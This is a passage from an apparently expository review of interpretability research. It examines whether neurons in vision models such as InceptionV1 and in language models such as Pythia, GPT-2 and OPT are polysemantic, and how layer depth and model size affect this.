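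Another neuron in mixed3b responds to curves in two very different orientations, which made it look like a good candidate for superposition. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each orientation and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the combined feature was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger penalties on activity. In these, the combined feature was weaker and the single-orientation features were stronger.

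We would expect this trend if the neuron combines two separate features, but the penalty alone could also produce it. The penalty applies to every active feature in the autoencoder, so if curves of the two orientations seldom occur together, a stronger penalty will favor a separate feature for each. Showing that the network treats the two curves as separate would require examining what later layers do with them.

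Gorton described the study as a very early report. It gives examples but no systematic count, so it doesn't estimate how many early neurons are polysemantic. It may also have missed some features because, in mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton trained each autoencoder on a single branch, assuming that a feature would stay within the branch whose filter size suited it best. Later experiments on all of mixed3b showed that many features spread across branches. Even the most concentrated feature had only about 80 percent of its positive weight on the branch with five-by-five filters.

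Cammarata is skeptical of autoencoders themselves and, according to 高, found that their features respond to a range of inputs several times broader than the original neurons do. If so, autoencoders can create mixtures as well as separate them. Gorton's gaps remain, since artificial curves either activate a neuron or don't. But gaps in coverage are not the same as polysemanticity, because a set of neurons can miss some orientations even if each responds to a single kind of curve.

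### The dispute over the cat-and-car neuron

Polysemanticity became widely known through neuron 55 in the block mixed4e, roughly two thirds of the way through InceptionV1. Cat faces, cat legs and car fronts all activate it. Olah and colleagues (2020) considered whether these share a visual property, and concluded from feature visualization that the neuron responds to each separately. Feature visualization starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase a neuron's activation. For this neuron, the resulting images contained the eyes and whiskers of cats, furry legs and the shiny fronts of cars.

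Cammarata, a co-author of the 2020 paper, withdrew this interpretation in October 2026. Cammarata now says the neuron detects V shapes and has nothing to do with cats or cars. 高 describes the two changes of method that led to this conclusion.

The first was a better form of feature visualization. According to Cammarata, optimization in the older version could easily increase a neuron's activation by adding whiskers or fur, because ImageNet contains many cats and dogs. Researchers then mistook these additions for what the neuron represented. The new version has settings that keep the optimization close to the path of activations that real photographs produce.

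The second change was to look at both of the neuron's poles. The positive pole responded to fox faces, jets of flame, the pointed fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray from a fireboat. The negative pole responded to round faces, balls and wheels.

The responses to flames and the fireboat are the best evidence for the new reading, because they would be expected from a detector of V shapes but not from a neuron for cats and cars. There is also independent reason to distrust the older images, since Zimmermann and colleagues found that feature visualizations helped people predict a unit's behavior less than real photographs did in all nine of their models, including GoogLeNet. Other units in this part of the network also group things by shape. In a GoogLeNet trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues found a unit in the same block that responded to white ellipsoids and to jets, and they described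 it as generalizing a concept.

The negative pole is weaker evidence. InceptionV1's neurons pass through a ReLU, so the next layer receives the same zero whether a wheel strongly inhibits the neuron or a blank wall leaves it at zero. *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) raises this objection to using inhibiting images in general. It also reports that in later layers, the images that most inhibit a unit often look unrelated to those that excite it. Clear opposites would therefore make this neuron unusual for its depth. The viewer may also be partly imagining the opposition, since people easily find a contrast between two sets of pictures once they look for one.

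"V shape" is also a loose description. A cat's ears, an open collar and a road running to the horizon all contain a V, and so could many pictures that do not activate the neuron. The idea needs tests that could count against it. One would be to show the network plain V outlines, without fur or metal, at different angles and sizes, as researchers did with artificial curves for the curve detectors. If the neuron detects V shapes, some of these outlines should activate it about as strongly as a cat's face does. If it responds to cats and cars separately, the outlines should activate it only weakly.

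Edited photographs would separate the two readings further. If Cammarata's account is right, rounding off a cat's face while keeping its eyes and whiskers should lower activation, and replacing the fur with another texture while keeping the V should leave activation high. The account would also have to explain the furry legs on the 2020 list, which are not obviously V-shaped. It would also help if raters judged random images from the whole range of activations without knowing which hypothesis was being tested.

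Researchers could also trace the neuron's connections. If it detects a shape, much of its input should come from detectors of slanted lines and corners, and removing these should reduce its response to both cats and cars. If it is a mixture, its responses to cats and cars should depend on different sets of earlier neurons, so removing the set for cats should leave its response to cars unchanged. The neuron could well fall between these cases, for example by responding to V shapes in general but more strongly to cats, because so many of the V shapes in its training data came from cats.

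Cammarata has also revised the example that introduced superposition, in which a car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to pass its signal to a group of dog neurons in the next layer. Olah and colleagues took this to mean that the network was storing the car feature in neurons it used mainly for dogs. According to 高, Cammarata's team traced the circuit, removed connections from it, and concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera. The many dogs in ImageNet had again skewed the older visualizations. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the combination that supposedly stored the car feature, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

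Other researchers have been cautious about the implications. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) collects several reactions to the essay as a whole. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but saw no reason to change the general picture of the field. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

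We cannot estimate what share of a layer is mixed from a single neuron, whoever is right about neuron 55. But the case suggests a bias in how people count mixed neurons. Raters tend to describe late neurons by naming objects, so a neuron that groups foxes, flames and boats by their outline will look to them like an arbitrary mixture. This error is less likely in early layers because nobody expects to find objects there.

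### Comparing whole models

Surveys of whole networks disagree about which networks are the most readable. Bau and colleagues counted the different concepts detected in each network's last convolutional layer, and ranked ResNet-152 first, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They concluded that deeper architectures seem to allow greater interpretability. But ResNet-152 has 2,048 channels in that layer and AlexNet has 256, so ResNet-152 had many more chances to match a concept. Width cannot explain the entire ranking, because VGG-16 ranked above GoogLeNet even though it has half as many channels.

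Zimmermann and colleagues instead used human judgments from the forced-choice test described earlier. They thought scale might help for two reasons. Networks trained on more data make more human-like decisions, so their features might be more human-like too. Larger networks also have more units, so they should rely less on superposition.

The nine models ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, a 2022 convolutional network with 89 million. WideResNet-50, a version of ResNet-50 with wider layers, and the very deep DenseNet-201 allowed comparisons of width and depth. ViT-B represented transformers. To study the effect of data, the researchers included versions of ResNet-50 and ViT-B trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images and versions trained by a method called CLIP on 400 million images with captions. The last model was a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial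 attacks, tiny changes to an image meant to make a network misclassify it.

The researchers drew 84 units at random from each model. For each combination of model and explanation type, at least 63 people completed 40 trials each. In total, the researchers collected more than 130,000 responses from over 1,900 people, and about 76,000 of those responses passed quality checks.

With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and neither WideResNet-50 nor the models trained on 400 million images stood out. People did better on GoogLeNet, the oldest and smallest model, than on ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. The models' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but with photographs it was unrelated to how predictable their units were.

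Zimmermann and colleagues suggest in their abstract that newer models may show a "regression", but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that scale did not help. Interpretability declined most clearly with rising model accuracy when people saw feature visualizations instead of photographs. Researchers had developed that technique mainly on GoogLeNet, and although Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted its most important settings for each model, they could not rule out that it still suited GoogLeNet best. The study could also have missed small differences between models. If scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 15 points, a sample of 84 units would estimate a model's average only to within about 3 points in either direction.

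In most of the models, a layer's depth had no substantial correlation with its score. The exceptions were the two CLIP models, which were trained on captioned images and in which later layers scored clearly higher than early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers more interpretable at the expense of early ones. The same architectures showed a much weaker correlation after training on ImageNet, so the data or the training method must be responsible. The study does not show which, because CLIP changes both.

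GoogLeNet's good result is hard to reconcile with its reputation for an unreadable last layer. The 84 units tested came only from the ends of its nine blocks, so about nine should have come from the last block. If those nine had been as unreadable as the circuits researchers thought, people should have scored near 50 percent on them. One explanation is that the test measures how predictable a neuron is, and a polysemantic neuron can be predictable too.

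*Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) later extended the comparison to more than 70 million units in 835 vision models. It replaced the crowd workers with a program that estimates how similar two images look to people, and used it to choose which test image was more like the strongly activating examples. More accurate models tended to have lower scores. The earlier study's tests with photographs had included too few models, only nine, to reveal this relation. Scores also varied with a layer's position and width, but these are hard to separate in a survey of already trained networks because convolutional networks usually have more channels in later layers.

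A score based on visual similarity can be low because a neuron responds to several unrelated features or because it responds to one abstract feature. Foxes, flames and a fireboat's spray look very different, so a detector of V shapes would score low even if it responded to nothing else. More accurate models may have more neurons that group dissimilar pictures by a shared feature, and this alone could produce the negative relation between the score and accuracy.

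Cammarata's results for modern vision models seem to conflict with those of Zimmermann and colleagues. Cammarata reports that more than 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer of recent architectures such as ConvNeXt were clearly readable, while Zimmermann and colleagues obtained lower scores on ConvNeXt-B than on GoogLeNet. But the two studies examined different units. Zimmermann and colleagues chose a layer at random and then a unit within it, so in a network with 50 eligible layers, fewer than two of the 84 units would come from the last layer on average. For most of the models, they also included channels read after a skip connection, which, like the coordinates of a transformer's residual stream, need not have individual meanings.

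The tools differed, as did the samples. Crowd workers had 18 example images and a few seconds or minutes for each choice, while Cammarata used improved visualizations, looked at both poles and could study a puzzling neuron for as long as needed. The percentages also measure different things. If people always chose correctly for readable units and guessed for all the others, a score of 80 percent would mean that 60 percent of units were readable. If 99 percent were readable, the score would be 99.5 percent. Workers make mistakes even on easy units, so the true share behind a score of 80 percent could be well above 60 percent, but the data don't show how far above.

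The two sets of results can therefore both be correct. Last-layer neurons in ConvNeXt may be readable to an expert with good tools while units elsewhere in the network remain hard for crowd workers to predict. To test this, the same raters would need to use the same tools on last-layer neurons from ConvNeXt and the original InceptionV1, without knowing which network each neuron came from. The images would need to cover several levels of activation, because when Zimmermann and colleagues tried harder versions of the forced-choice test on two ResNet-50 models, the units that people predicted best from extreme images were often not the ones they predicted best from more ordinary ones.

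## Surveys of language models: early, middle and late layers

In the best-known survey of language models, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) concluded that many neurons in early layers respond to a large variety of unrelated word combinations, while some neurons in middle layers seem to have a single function, such as recognizing French. This is the opposite of the pattern in image classifiers, where researchers have had the least trouble interpreting neurons near the input. Late layers are hard to compare with earlier ones, because the words that a late neuron promotes often describe it better than the text that activates it.

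### How the researchers searched for neurons

Gurnee and colleagues studied seven models from Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on the same text in the same order. The models have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 neurons. The researchers looked for more than 100 features in ten groups, including human languages, programming languages, parts of speech, mathematical notation, 21 compound words, and facts about people, such as their occupations.

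They used sparse probing to find the few neurons that best identify each feature. To build a probe for French, they averaged each neuron's activations over each labelled passage and kept the 1,024 neurons in a layer whose averages differed most between French passages and the rest. They then trained a logistic regression on these neurons, a classifier that gives each neuron a weight, adds up the weighted activations and turns the sum into a probability. They repeatedly dropped the neurons with the smallest weights and retrained the classifier on the rest until *k* neurons remained, with *k* ranging from 256 down to 1. They tested each probe on new text.

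They scored probes by F1, which combines precision (the share of passages labelled French that are French) and recall (the share of French passages that the probe finds). If a probe labels 100 passages as French, is right about 80 of them and misses 20 other French passages, precision and recall are both 80 percent and F1 is 0.80. Averaged over features and models, the best single neuron scored about 0.83 and the best eight about 0.89. A random neuron scored 0.57 and eight random neurons 0.76, so one well-chosen neuron was more informative than eight random ones.

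A neuron can score high without being monosemantic. One neuron scored above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The others came from section headings, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negative examples to lower the score. A low score for one neuron is ambiguous too. If a probe needs three neurons to recognize living female soccer players, the model may have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing soccer. For some features, no small set of neurons was enough. A probe needed about 1,000 neurons to tell true statements from false ones with 90 percent accuracy.

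### Word combinations in early layers

"Social security" is two tokens but means something neither word means alone. For each of 21 such compounds, Gurnee and colleagues collected 2,000 short passages that ended with the compound and 8,000 that ended with one of its words next to a different word. Many single neurons in early layers separated the two groups almost perfectly.

On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. A neuron in the second layer of the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven". Of its 20 strongest activations in 10 billion tokens, 16 came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would have thought it detected a piece of German vocabulary.

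Later layers can still identify a phrase by combining several such neurons. For example, three neurons might each have an activation of 4 on "social security", while one also has an activation of 7 on "prime factors", another has 7 on "blood pressure" and the third has 7 on "living room". No single neuron reliably indicates "social security", but their activations sum to 12 for that phrase and only 7 for each of the others. Gurnee and colleagues found three real neurons that worked much like this. Their summed activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data.

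The researchers described this as the first example of superposition among neurons in a real language model. They showed directly that the neurons were polysemantic, but they only inferred that the layer represents more features than it has neurons, because they did not count the features. They ruled out the alternative that the features lie in arbitrary directions unrelated to neurons, because the 50 best neurons in a layer identified compounds better than the 50 best directions in a random set of coordinates.

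The study does not estimate what share of early neurons are polysemantic, but its additional examples suggest that the share is high. They show the first neuron in the second layer of each of the seven models, and each of these neurons responded to unrelated phrases. The researchers probably picked that position arbitrarily. If so, and if only half of such neurons were polysemantic, the chance that all seven would be is 1 in 128.

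### Why early layers might mix more

Tokenization splits some words into pieces and separates words that belong together, so a language model's early layers have to recognize which tokens form a unit. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion possible pairs. Most never occur, but even the common ones could greatly outnumber the neurons in a layer. The largest Pythia model has 16,384 neurons per layer.

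Token combinations are also unusually easy to store in shared neurons. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two ways features that share neurons can interfere. When only one feature is present, the model must not also register the other, which is fairly easy because a nonlinearity can cut off the weaker signal. When both are present, the model must detect both, which is much harder. If two independent features each occur on one token in 1,000, exactly one of them is present on about 2 tokens in 1,000, but both on only one in a million. Token combinations never produce the harder case, because a token that completes "social security" cannot also complete "prime factors".

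A compound is also either present or absent, and a neuron can detect it from the current token and the one before. Recognizing French may require adding up many small clues. The result is more like a probability than a yes or no, so interference from other features does more damage. A model also uses the language of a text on nearly every token, so errors would affect many predictions, which may justify a dedicated neuron.

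In Bricken and colleagues' example of four features that never occur together, a neuron that responded to two of them gave a lower loss than one that responded to a single feature. Mutual exclusion might therefore produce many mixed neurons in early layers even if those layers had enough neurons for every phrase.

### An indirect sign in the weights

Gurnee and colleagues argued that the first quarter of a model's MLP layers use substantially more superposition than the rest. Their evidence was that the product of each neuron's bias (a constant added before the nonlinearity) and the length of its input weight vector was far more negative in early layers.

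A toy model explains why this could be a sign of superposition. Place *n* features that never occur together at equal distances around a circle of radius *r*, so that they share two dimensions. Then give each feature a ReLU neuron whose input vector points toward it and also has length *r*. A neuron receives r² when its own feature is present and r² · cos(2π/*n*) when a neighboring one is. For it to output 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, the bias has to cancel the neighbor's signal exactly, which requires

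r² = 1 / (1 − cos(2π/n)) and bias = −r² · cos(2π/n)

With five features, the input vectors have length 1.20 and the bias is −0.45, so their product is −0.54. With ten features, the vectors have length 2.29 and the bias is −4.24, so the product is −9.7. As more features share the two dimensions, the input vectors must be longer and the biases more negative.

This evidence is indirect because every neuron in the toy model is monosemantic. The model has as many neurons as features, and the features are crowded into the two dimensions that the neurons read from, which correspond to the residual stream. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that crowding in the residual stream may go along with crowding among neurons. They also accept that something other than superposition could produce the same weights. A neuron that detects any rare event may need a strongly negative bias to stay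 inactive otherwise.

### Context neurons in middle layers

The researchers expected features that describe a whole passage to have dedicated neurons, and they found candidates mostly in middle layers. In the 16-layer model with 1 billion parameters, one neuron in the seventh layer responds to the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. Other neurons respond to French text or to US patents.

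To test what these neurons do, the researchers set them to zero one at a time. The model's loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responds to and hardly changed on other text. This is better evidence than a probe's score because it shows that the neuron's effect on predictions is also specific to that text. In the smallest model, removing one neuron raised the loss on French by 8 percent. In the largest, which has about 43 times as many neurons, it raised the loss by only 0.2 percent, so no single neuron was nearly as important.

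Gurnee and colleagues still considered it extremely difficult to prove that a neuron is monosemantic. Their French neuron also fires on French names in other languages, and many of their code neurons don't fire on comments. These exceptions are easy to understand, but a neuron could also respond to a very rare, unrelated phrase that none of the tests contained.

The contrast between early and middle layers also partly reflects which features were studied in each. The detailed evidence from early layers concerns compound words, which are especially suited to sharing neurons, while the evidence from middle layers concerns broad contexts, which are especially unsuited to it. The study shows that both polysemantic and monosemantic neurons exist and where the clearest examples are, but not that a typical middle-layer neuron is monosemantic.

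### How sparsity changed with model size

On average, larger Pythia models represented features more sparsely, meaning probes needed fewer neurons to identify them. The trend was clear for programming languages and facts about people, but sparsity hardly changed for parts of speech and compound words. For some very simple text features, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

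The researchers suggest two reasons for this uneven pattern. Larger models learn rarer features, so some features get their own neuron only above a certain model size. Larger models may also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and online posts written in capitals. A single-neuron probe for capital letters would then do worse on the large model, even though that model's neurons are more specific. Sparsity and polysemanticity can therefore change independently.

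Gurnee and colleagues compared the models only by total size, but the Pythia family could be used to study width and depth separately. The models with 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters both have 24 layers, but the larger one has twice as many neurons in each. The models with 1 billion and 1.4 billion parameters have equally wide layers, but the smaller one has 16 layers and the larger one has 24.

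### From tokens to concepts and back

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues examined models with 16 to 64 layers and proposed that early neurons assemble words. They used a modified activation function that made early neurons much easier to interpret, and they found that neurons served a different function at each depth.

Early neurons often turn tokens into meaningful units. One fires on the token "ing" when it completes "Trending". Others represent a word in a particular language, such as "die" in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Neurons in middle layers respond to more abstract properties. For example, one fires on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons often turn a concept back into tokens. One in the last layer fires on "st" and makes "rag" more likely to come next, which helps the model spell out "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues called these observations very preliminary.

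Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found support for a similar sequence by removing whole layers or swapping neighboring ones in Pythia, GPT-2 and Phi models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Removing the first layer ruined the predictions, but removing or swapping middle layers did little damage. Early attention heads, which copy information between tokens, attended mostly to the last few tokens, which they would need to do to join pieces of words. The researchers proposed four stages: joining tokens, building features, forming predictions from about the midpoint on, and sharpening those predictions at the end. They stress that the stages have fuzzy boundaries and can overlap. The stages describe what layers do and don't show how polysemantic their neurons are.

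### Neurons that recur across training runs

Another way to find readable neurons is to train the same network several times and look for neurons that reappear. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, using five copies of GPT-2 medium that differed only in their random starting weights. Each copy has 24 layers and 98,304 neurons. The researchers expected that neurons found in every copy, which they called universal, would be more likely to be monosemantic.

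They ran the copies on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in the first copy, they found the neuron in each of the other four copies with the most strongly correlated activations, and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline, the best correlations they could get with random combinations of a layer's neurons. They counted a neuron as universal if the difference was above 0.5.

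Only 1,253 neurons, about 1.3 percent, qualified as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M but 4.2 percent in GPT-2 small. A neuron's best match was usually at a similar depth, which suggests that neurons specialize by layer. Most universal neurons had clear interpretations, and many belonged to families with a typical location.

| Family | What the neurons do | Where they are most common |
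|---|---|---|
| Single-token | Fire on one word, part of a word or letter | First two layers |
| Position | Fire at certain positions in the text | First three layers |
| Previous-token | Fire after a particular token, such as one with a comma | Fifth to seventh layers |
| Syntax | Fire on negation, plurals or verb forms | No particular depth |
| Prediction | Make a set of tokens more likely, such as years | Second half, increasingly toward the end |
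| Suppression | Make a set of tokens less likely, such as those with an opening parenthesis | Last few layers |
| Entropy | Make the model more or less certain of its prediction | Last two layers |

Another group of neurons responds to topics, such as places in Canada or medical text. The researchers repeated the analysis of prediction and suppression neurons on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and found largely the same pattern.

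Late neurons can have a clear effect even if their inputs look varied. A suppression neuron for year tokens fires most often when the next token is a year, apparently because it tempers a prediction from other neurons. Years can follow all sorts of text, so a rater who saw only the preceding words might well call this neuron polysemantic. This may partly explain a result from a 2023 study by Foote and colleagues, summarized in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), in which automatic descriptions based on activating text fit early neurons well and later ones less well. The study used models with the same modified activation function as Elhage's team.

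The 1.3 percent doesn't estimate how many neurons are monosemantic, because monosemantic neurons can fail the test and polysemantic ones can pass. One copy of the model might have a single neuron for sports while another has separate neurons for baseball and hockey. All three could be readable and still fail because none has a close match in the other copy. For example, two polysemantic neurons in different copies could pass if both have an activation of 10 on topic A, which appears in 1 percent of inputs, and an activation of 1 on a second topic, different for each neuron, that appears in 5 percent. Their correlation would be 0.95, even though they mostly fire on different inputs. The researchers consider this kind of partial overlap a possible explanation for the many near-duplicates they found within a single model.

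The universal neurons also weaken the earlier argument from weights. They tended to have large weights and strongly negative biases compared with other neurons in the same layer, a pattern that was interpreted as a sign of superposition in the 2023 study. But they were also inactive most of the time and occasionally very active, as expected of monosemantic neurons. The pattern may therefore indicate that a neuron detects something rare and specific, whether or not it also detects other things.

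*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked universal neurons in five GPT-2 models over the course of training. They appeared early in training and became steadily more common, especially in deeper layers, and more than 80 percent of them were still universal at later checkpoints. Universal neurons in the first layer had a disproportionate effect on the model's output.

### High-level context in the first layer

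Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, found that hundreds of the 3,072 neurons in the first layer of GPT-2 small respond to the topic of a whole passage. Such neurons should be rare in that layer if early neurons mostly assemble words.

Gibson started with six attention heads that spread their attention widely over the preceding text. Their combined output is approximately a weighted sum over the words in that text, and each word's share of the sum barely depends on what the other words are. Gibson could therefore calculate, from the model's weights and one sample text for calibration, how much each word in the vocabulary would raise or lower a neuron's input. Neuron 704 distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. The words that raise its input most include "favour", "Labour" and "BBC", and those that lower it most include "favor", "color" and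 "Texas". Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code. On 1,000 texts, the calculated effects had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real ones.

The method avoids one source of the interpretability illusion because it does not select a neuron's strongest examples from a dataset. But Gibson always used "the" as the current token and measured only how the surrounding text changed the neuron's input, so a neuron that passes this test might also respond to several unrelated tokens. Gibson also had a language model label the neurons from lists of words and leave out those dominated by odd fragments, so the labelled neurons are a selected set. The result therefore shows that many first-layer neurons are sensitive to context, but not that they are monosemantic.

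It is compatible with a good deal of mixing. A neuron for the German word "die" must detect both the current token and the language, so sensitivity to context may be part of interpreting tokens. But it contradicts a simple division in which early neurons respond to phrases and only middle neurons respond to topics.

Differences between architectures explain some of the apparent conflict. In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP block, so even the first layer's neurons receive information about the preceding text. In Pythia, the two run in parallel, so the first MLP block depends only on the current token, as Lad and colleagues point out. First-layer neurons in the two families therefore receive different information, and Pythia's early phrase neurons appear only from the second layer onward.

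### Evidence from newer and larger models

Most of these findings come from small models released before 2025. The 2023 survey and the experiments with removed layers used models of at most 6.9 billion parameters, and the matching of neurons across training runs covered only models with a few hundred million. Gibson's study is more recent, but it examined GPT-2 small, which dates from 2019. Elhage and colleagues studied models of up to about 50 billion parameters, though only with their modified activation function. GPT-2 and Pythia also have ungated neurons, unlike most current models.

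Later work has confirmed the early token-joining stage more firmly than the mixing. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found signs of token-joining in the weights alone. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (Busigin and Pinter, 2026) traced the process by copying activations between paired runs of a model. It located the process in layer 1 of Llama2-7B and found the same two steps in twelve models from eight families. The process took one to five layers in models that encode positions by rotating vectors, as most current ones do, and five to ten in models with learned position vectors, such as GPT-2.

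The first quarter of layers is roughly two to eight layers in the Pythia models, which have 6 to 32 layers, but would be 20 in a model with 80. If joining tokens takes about five layers however deep the model is, and is the main reason for early mixing, the mixed region should be a much smaller fraction of a large model than of a small one.

Polysemanticity scores that compare the meanings of inputs could exaggerate how polysemantic early layers are, because neurons that detect particular words are most common near the input. A neuron that fires on "bank" in texts about rivers and about money may only detect the word, but such a score will count it as polysemantic. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters on words with several meanings. Among the neurons that standard scores flagged as polysemantic, about 57 percent of the pairs of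 inputs that activated them shared a word form.

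## Comparisons of small and large language models

Studies that compare language models of different sizes seem to disagree about whether neurons are less polysemantic in larger models. GPT-4's explanations were worse for neurons in larger models, which might mean that those neurons are more polysemantic. But larger models also have more neurons that respond to a single word, and a smaller share of their neurons fires on each token. Most of these studies measured how easy neurons are to explain or how rarely they fire, rather than polysemanticity itself, and either can change with model size while the share of polysemantic neurons stays the same.

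### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2

In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published automatically generated explanations of all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They scored each explanation by the correlation between the activations GPT-4 predicted from it and the neuron's real activations. More than 1,000 neurons, or about 0.3 percent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8.

The correlation was a substitute for a better test that takes more computation. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), a set of notes for a university seminar, describes this test. Researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones, measure how far the model's output shifts, and compare this with the shift from replacing them with the neuron's mean activation. If the mean shifts the output by 0.010 and the predicted activations shift it by 0.004, the explanation scores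 1 − 0.004/0.010 = 0.6. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score.

Explanation scores were lower in deeper layers. They rose slowly as OpenAI used more capable models to write the explanations, but Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet" as the model under study grows. OpenAI also got better scores by training models with different activation functions, including a sparse one. This suggests that the score depends on both the network and the model that explains it, though sparser activations may simply be easier to predict.

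### More mixing or a weak explainer

The lower scores in larger models could mean that their neurons are more polysemantic, or only that GPT-4 explained them poorly. OpenAI acknowledged that a neuron with a poor score might be highly polysemantic or might represent a single concept that people have no word for. GPT-4's explanations were also worse than those written by humans, so some of the low scores were due to the explainer. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that scores for sparse autoencoder features also depend on the models used to explain and score them. Larger explainers wrote better explanations, up to a point, and larger scoring models gave higher scores to the same explanations.

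The method also used only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that fires on periods. Such a neuron might cause the next word to be capitalized or help the model count sentences, but an explanation based on the text would be the same in both cases. This is a particular problem for neurons in late layers, and Shone and Dunlap found that the automatic description of their "John" neuron did not mention John.

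Rare firing can also lower scores. A neuron that fires on one token in 10,000 has only a 6 percent chance of firing anywhere in ten random excerpts of 64 tokens, the length OpenAI used, so random text is nearly useless for testing its explanation. OpenAI therefore also reported scores on a mixture of random excerpts and excerpts that activate the neuron strongly. If neurons in larger models fire more rarely, scores on random text will become less reliable as models grow, even if every neuron has one function.

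Human ratings give some reason to doubt that neurons become more polysemantic as models grow. Elhage and colleagues had people judge neurons in ordinary transformers of different sizes, and the share that seemed interpretable stayed roughly flat as size increased. The raters saw only the examples that activated each neuron most strongly, so they could have missed polysemanticity at lower activations. But they should have noticed if those top examples had become much more varied.

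In one experiment, OpenAI researchers started from random directions in layer 10 and adjusted each one to make its activations match GPT-4's predictions more closely. These directions reached an average score of 0.718 on the mixture of excerpts, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, and the average direction beat about 98.5 percent of neurons. This shows that GPT-4 could explain something in that layer. The gap does not show how many neurons were polysemantic, because the procedure selected only the directions for being easy to explain.

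High scores are not fully trustworthy either. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-4 explanations and found high error rates even among the most confident ones. It also tested whether neurons cause the behavior that their explanations imply. For example, if a neuron represents years, copying its activation from a prompt about another year into "The year after 1990 is" should change the model's answer from 1991. The explained neurons had little or no such effect. The 2023 scores therefore show that one explanation method worked less well on larger models, but they are weak evidence that those models' neurons were more polysemantic.

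### Unused and specialized neurons in OPT

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) used a simpler measure that needs no explainer. It recorded only whether each neuron fired in OPT, a family of models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so an inactive neuron outputs exactly zero. A single layer of the largest model has 36,864 neurons, as many as all 12 layers of the smallest model combined.

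The researchers ran the models on more than 20 million tokens from sources such as Wikipedia, court opinions, medical abstracts and computer code. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, over 70 percent of the neurons never fired. Larger models had more of these dead neurons, and their remaining neurons fired less often. The dead neurons were all in the first half of each network.

Some neurons classified as dead may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. A neuron that responds to a pattern appearing once in 100 million tokens has an 82 percent chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million. Larger models learn rarer patterns, so this error probably grows with model size. Voita and colleagues accepted this possibility but thought it would support their view that large models assign neurons to specific concepts.

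They had better evidence for that view in neurons they called token detectors. A neuron qualified if five or fewer tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations and it fired at least 95 percent of the time when those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, more than any smaller one. Most responded to variants of a single word, such as "weather" with and without a capital letter. The test counts all of a neuron's activations, including weak ones, so a second role could account for at most 5 percent of them. These neurons are among the clearest examples of monosemantic neurons in language models.

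Detectors, the neurons that fire on at most five tokens, make up only 0.2 percent of the roughly 2.36 million neurons in OPT-66B's 64 layers. This figure is a lower limit on the share of monosemantic neurons, because the five-token test excludes neurons for broader features such as French or medical text, which would fire on far more tokens.

The detectors in different layers mostly cover different tokens. No layer of the largest model has detectors for more than about 1,500 tokens, but together the layers cover over 10,000. Many detectors have a clear effect on the output. One in layer 10 fires on "school" and makes "girl", "boy" and "district" more likely but "school" itself less likely. More than 80 percent of the detectors write vectors that point away from the tokens that trigger them, apparently to clear the current token from the residual stream before the model predicts the next one.

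Voita and colleagues also found neurons whose firing depends mainly on a token's position. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off over regular ranges of positions, and together they cover the whole text without redundancy. These oscillating neurons were the most common positional type in models below 6.7 billion parameters and were absent from larger ones. Each has a single function but fires on every kind of text, so someone reading the examples that activate it most would probably call it polysemantic. Larger models could therefore look less polysemantic partly because they lack these neurons.

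The model with 350 million parameters did not follow the pattern. It had no dead neurons, and its neurons responded to many different tokens. This is probably because, unlike the other models, it applies normalization after each attention and MLP block.

### Why rarer firing does not mean cleaner neurons

Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers have many neurons for each concept they represent, so individual neurons can be dedicated to single concepts. Early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which the researchers consider limited in number, while later layers deal with meanings, which are too numerous for dedicated neurons. This seems to contradict Gurnee and colleagues, who found that early neurons in Pythia respond to many unrelated phrases.

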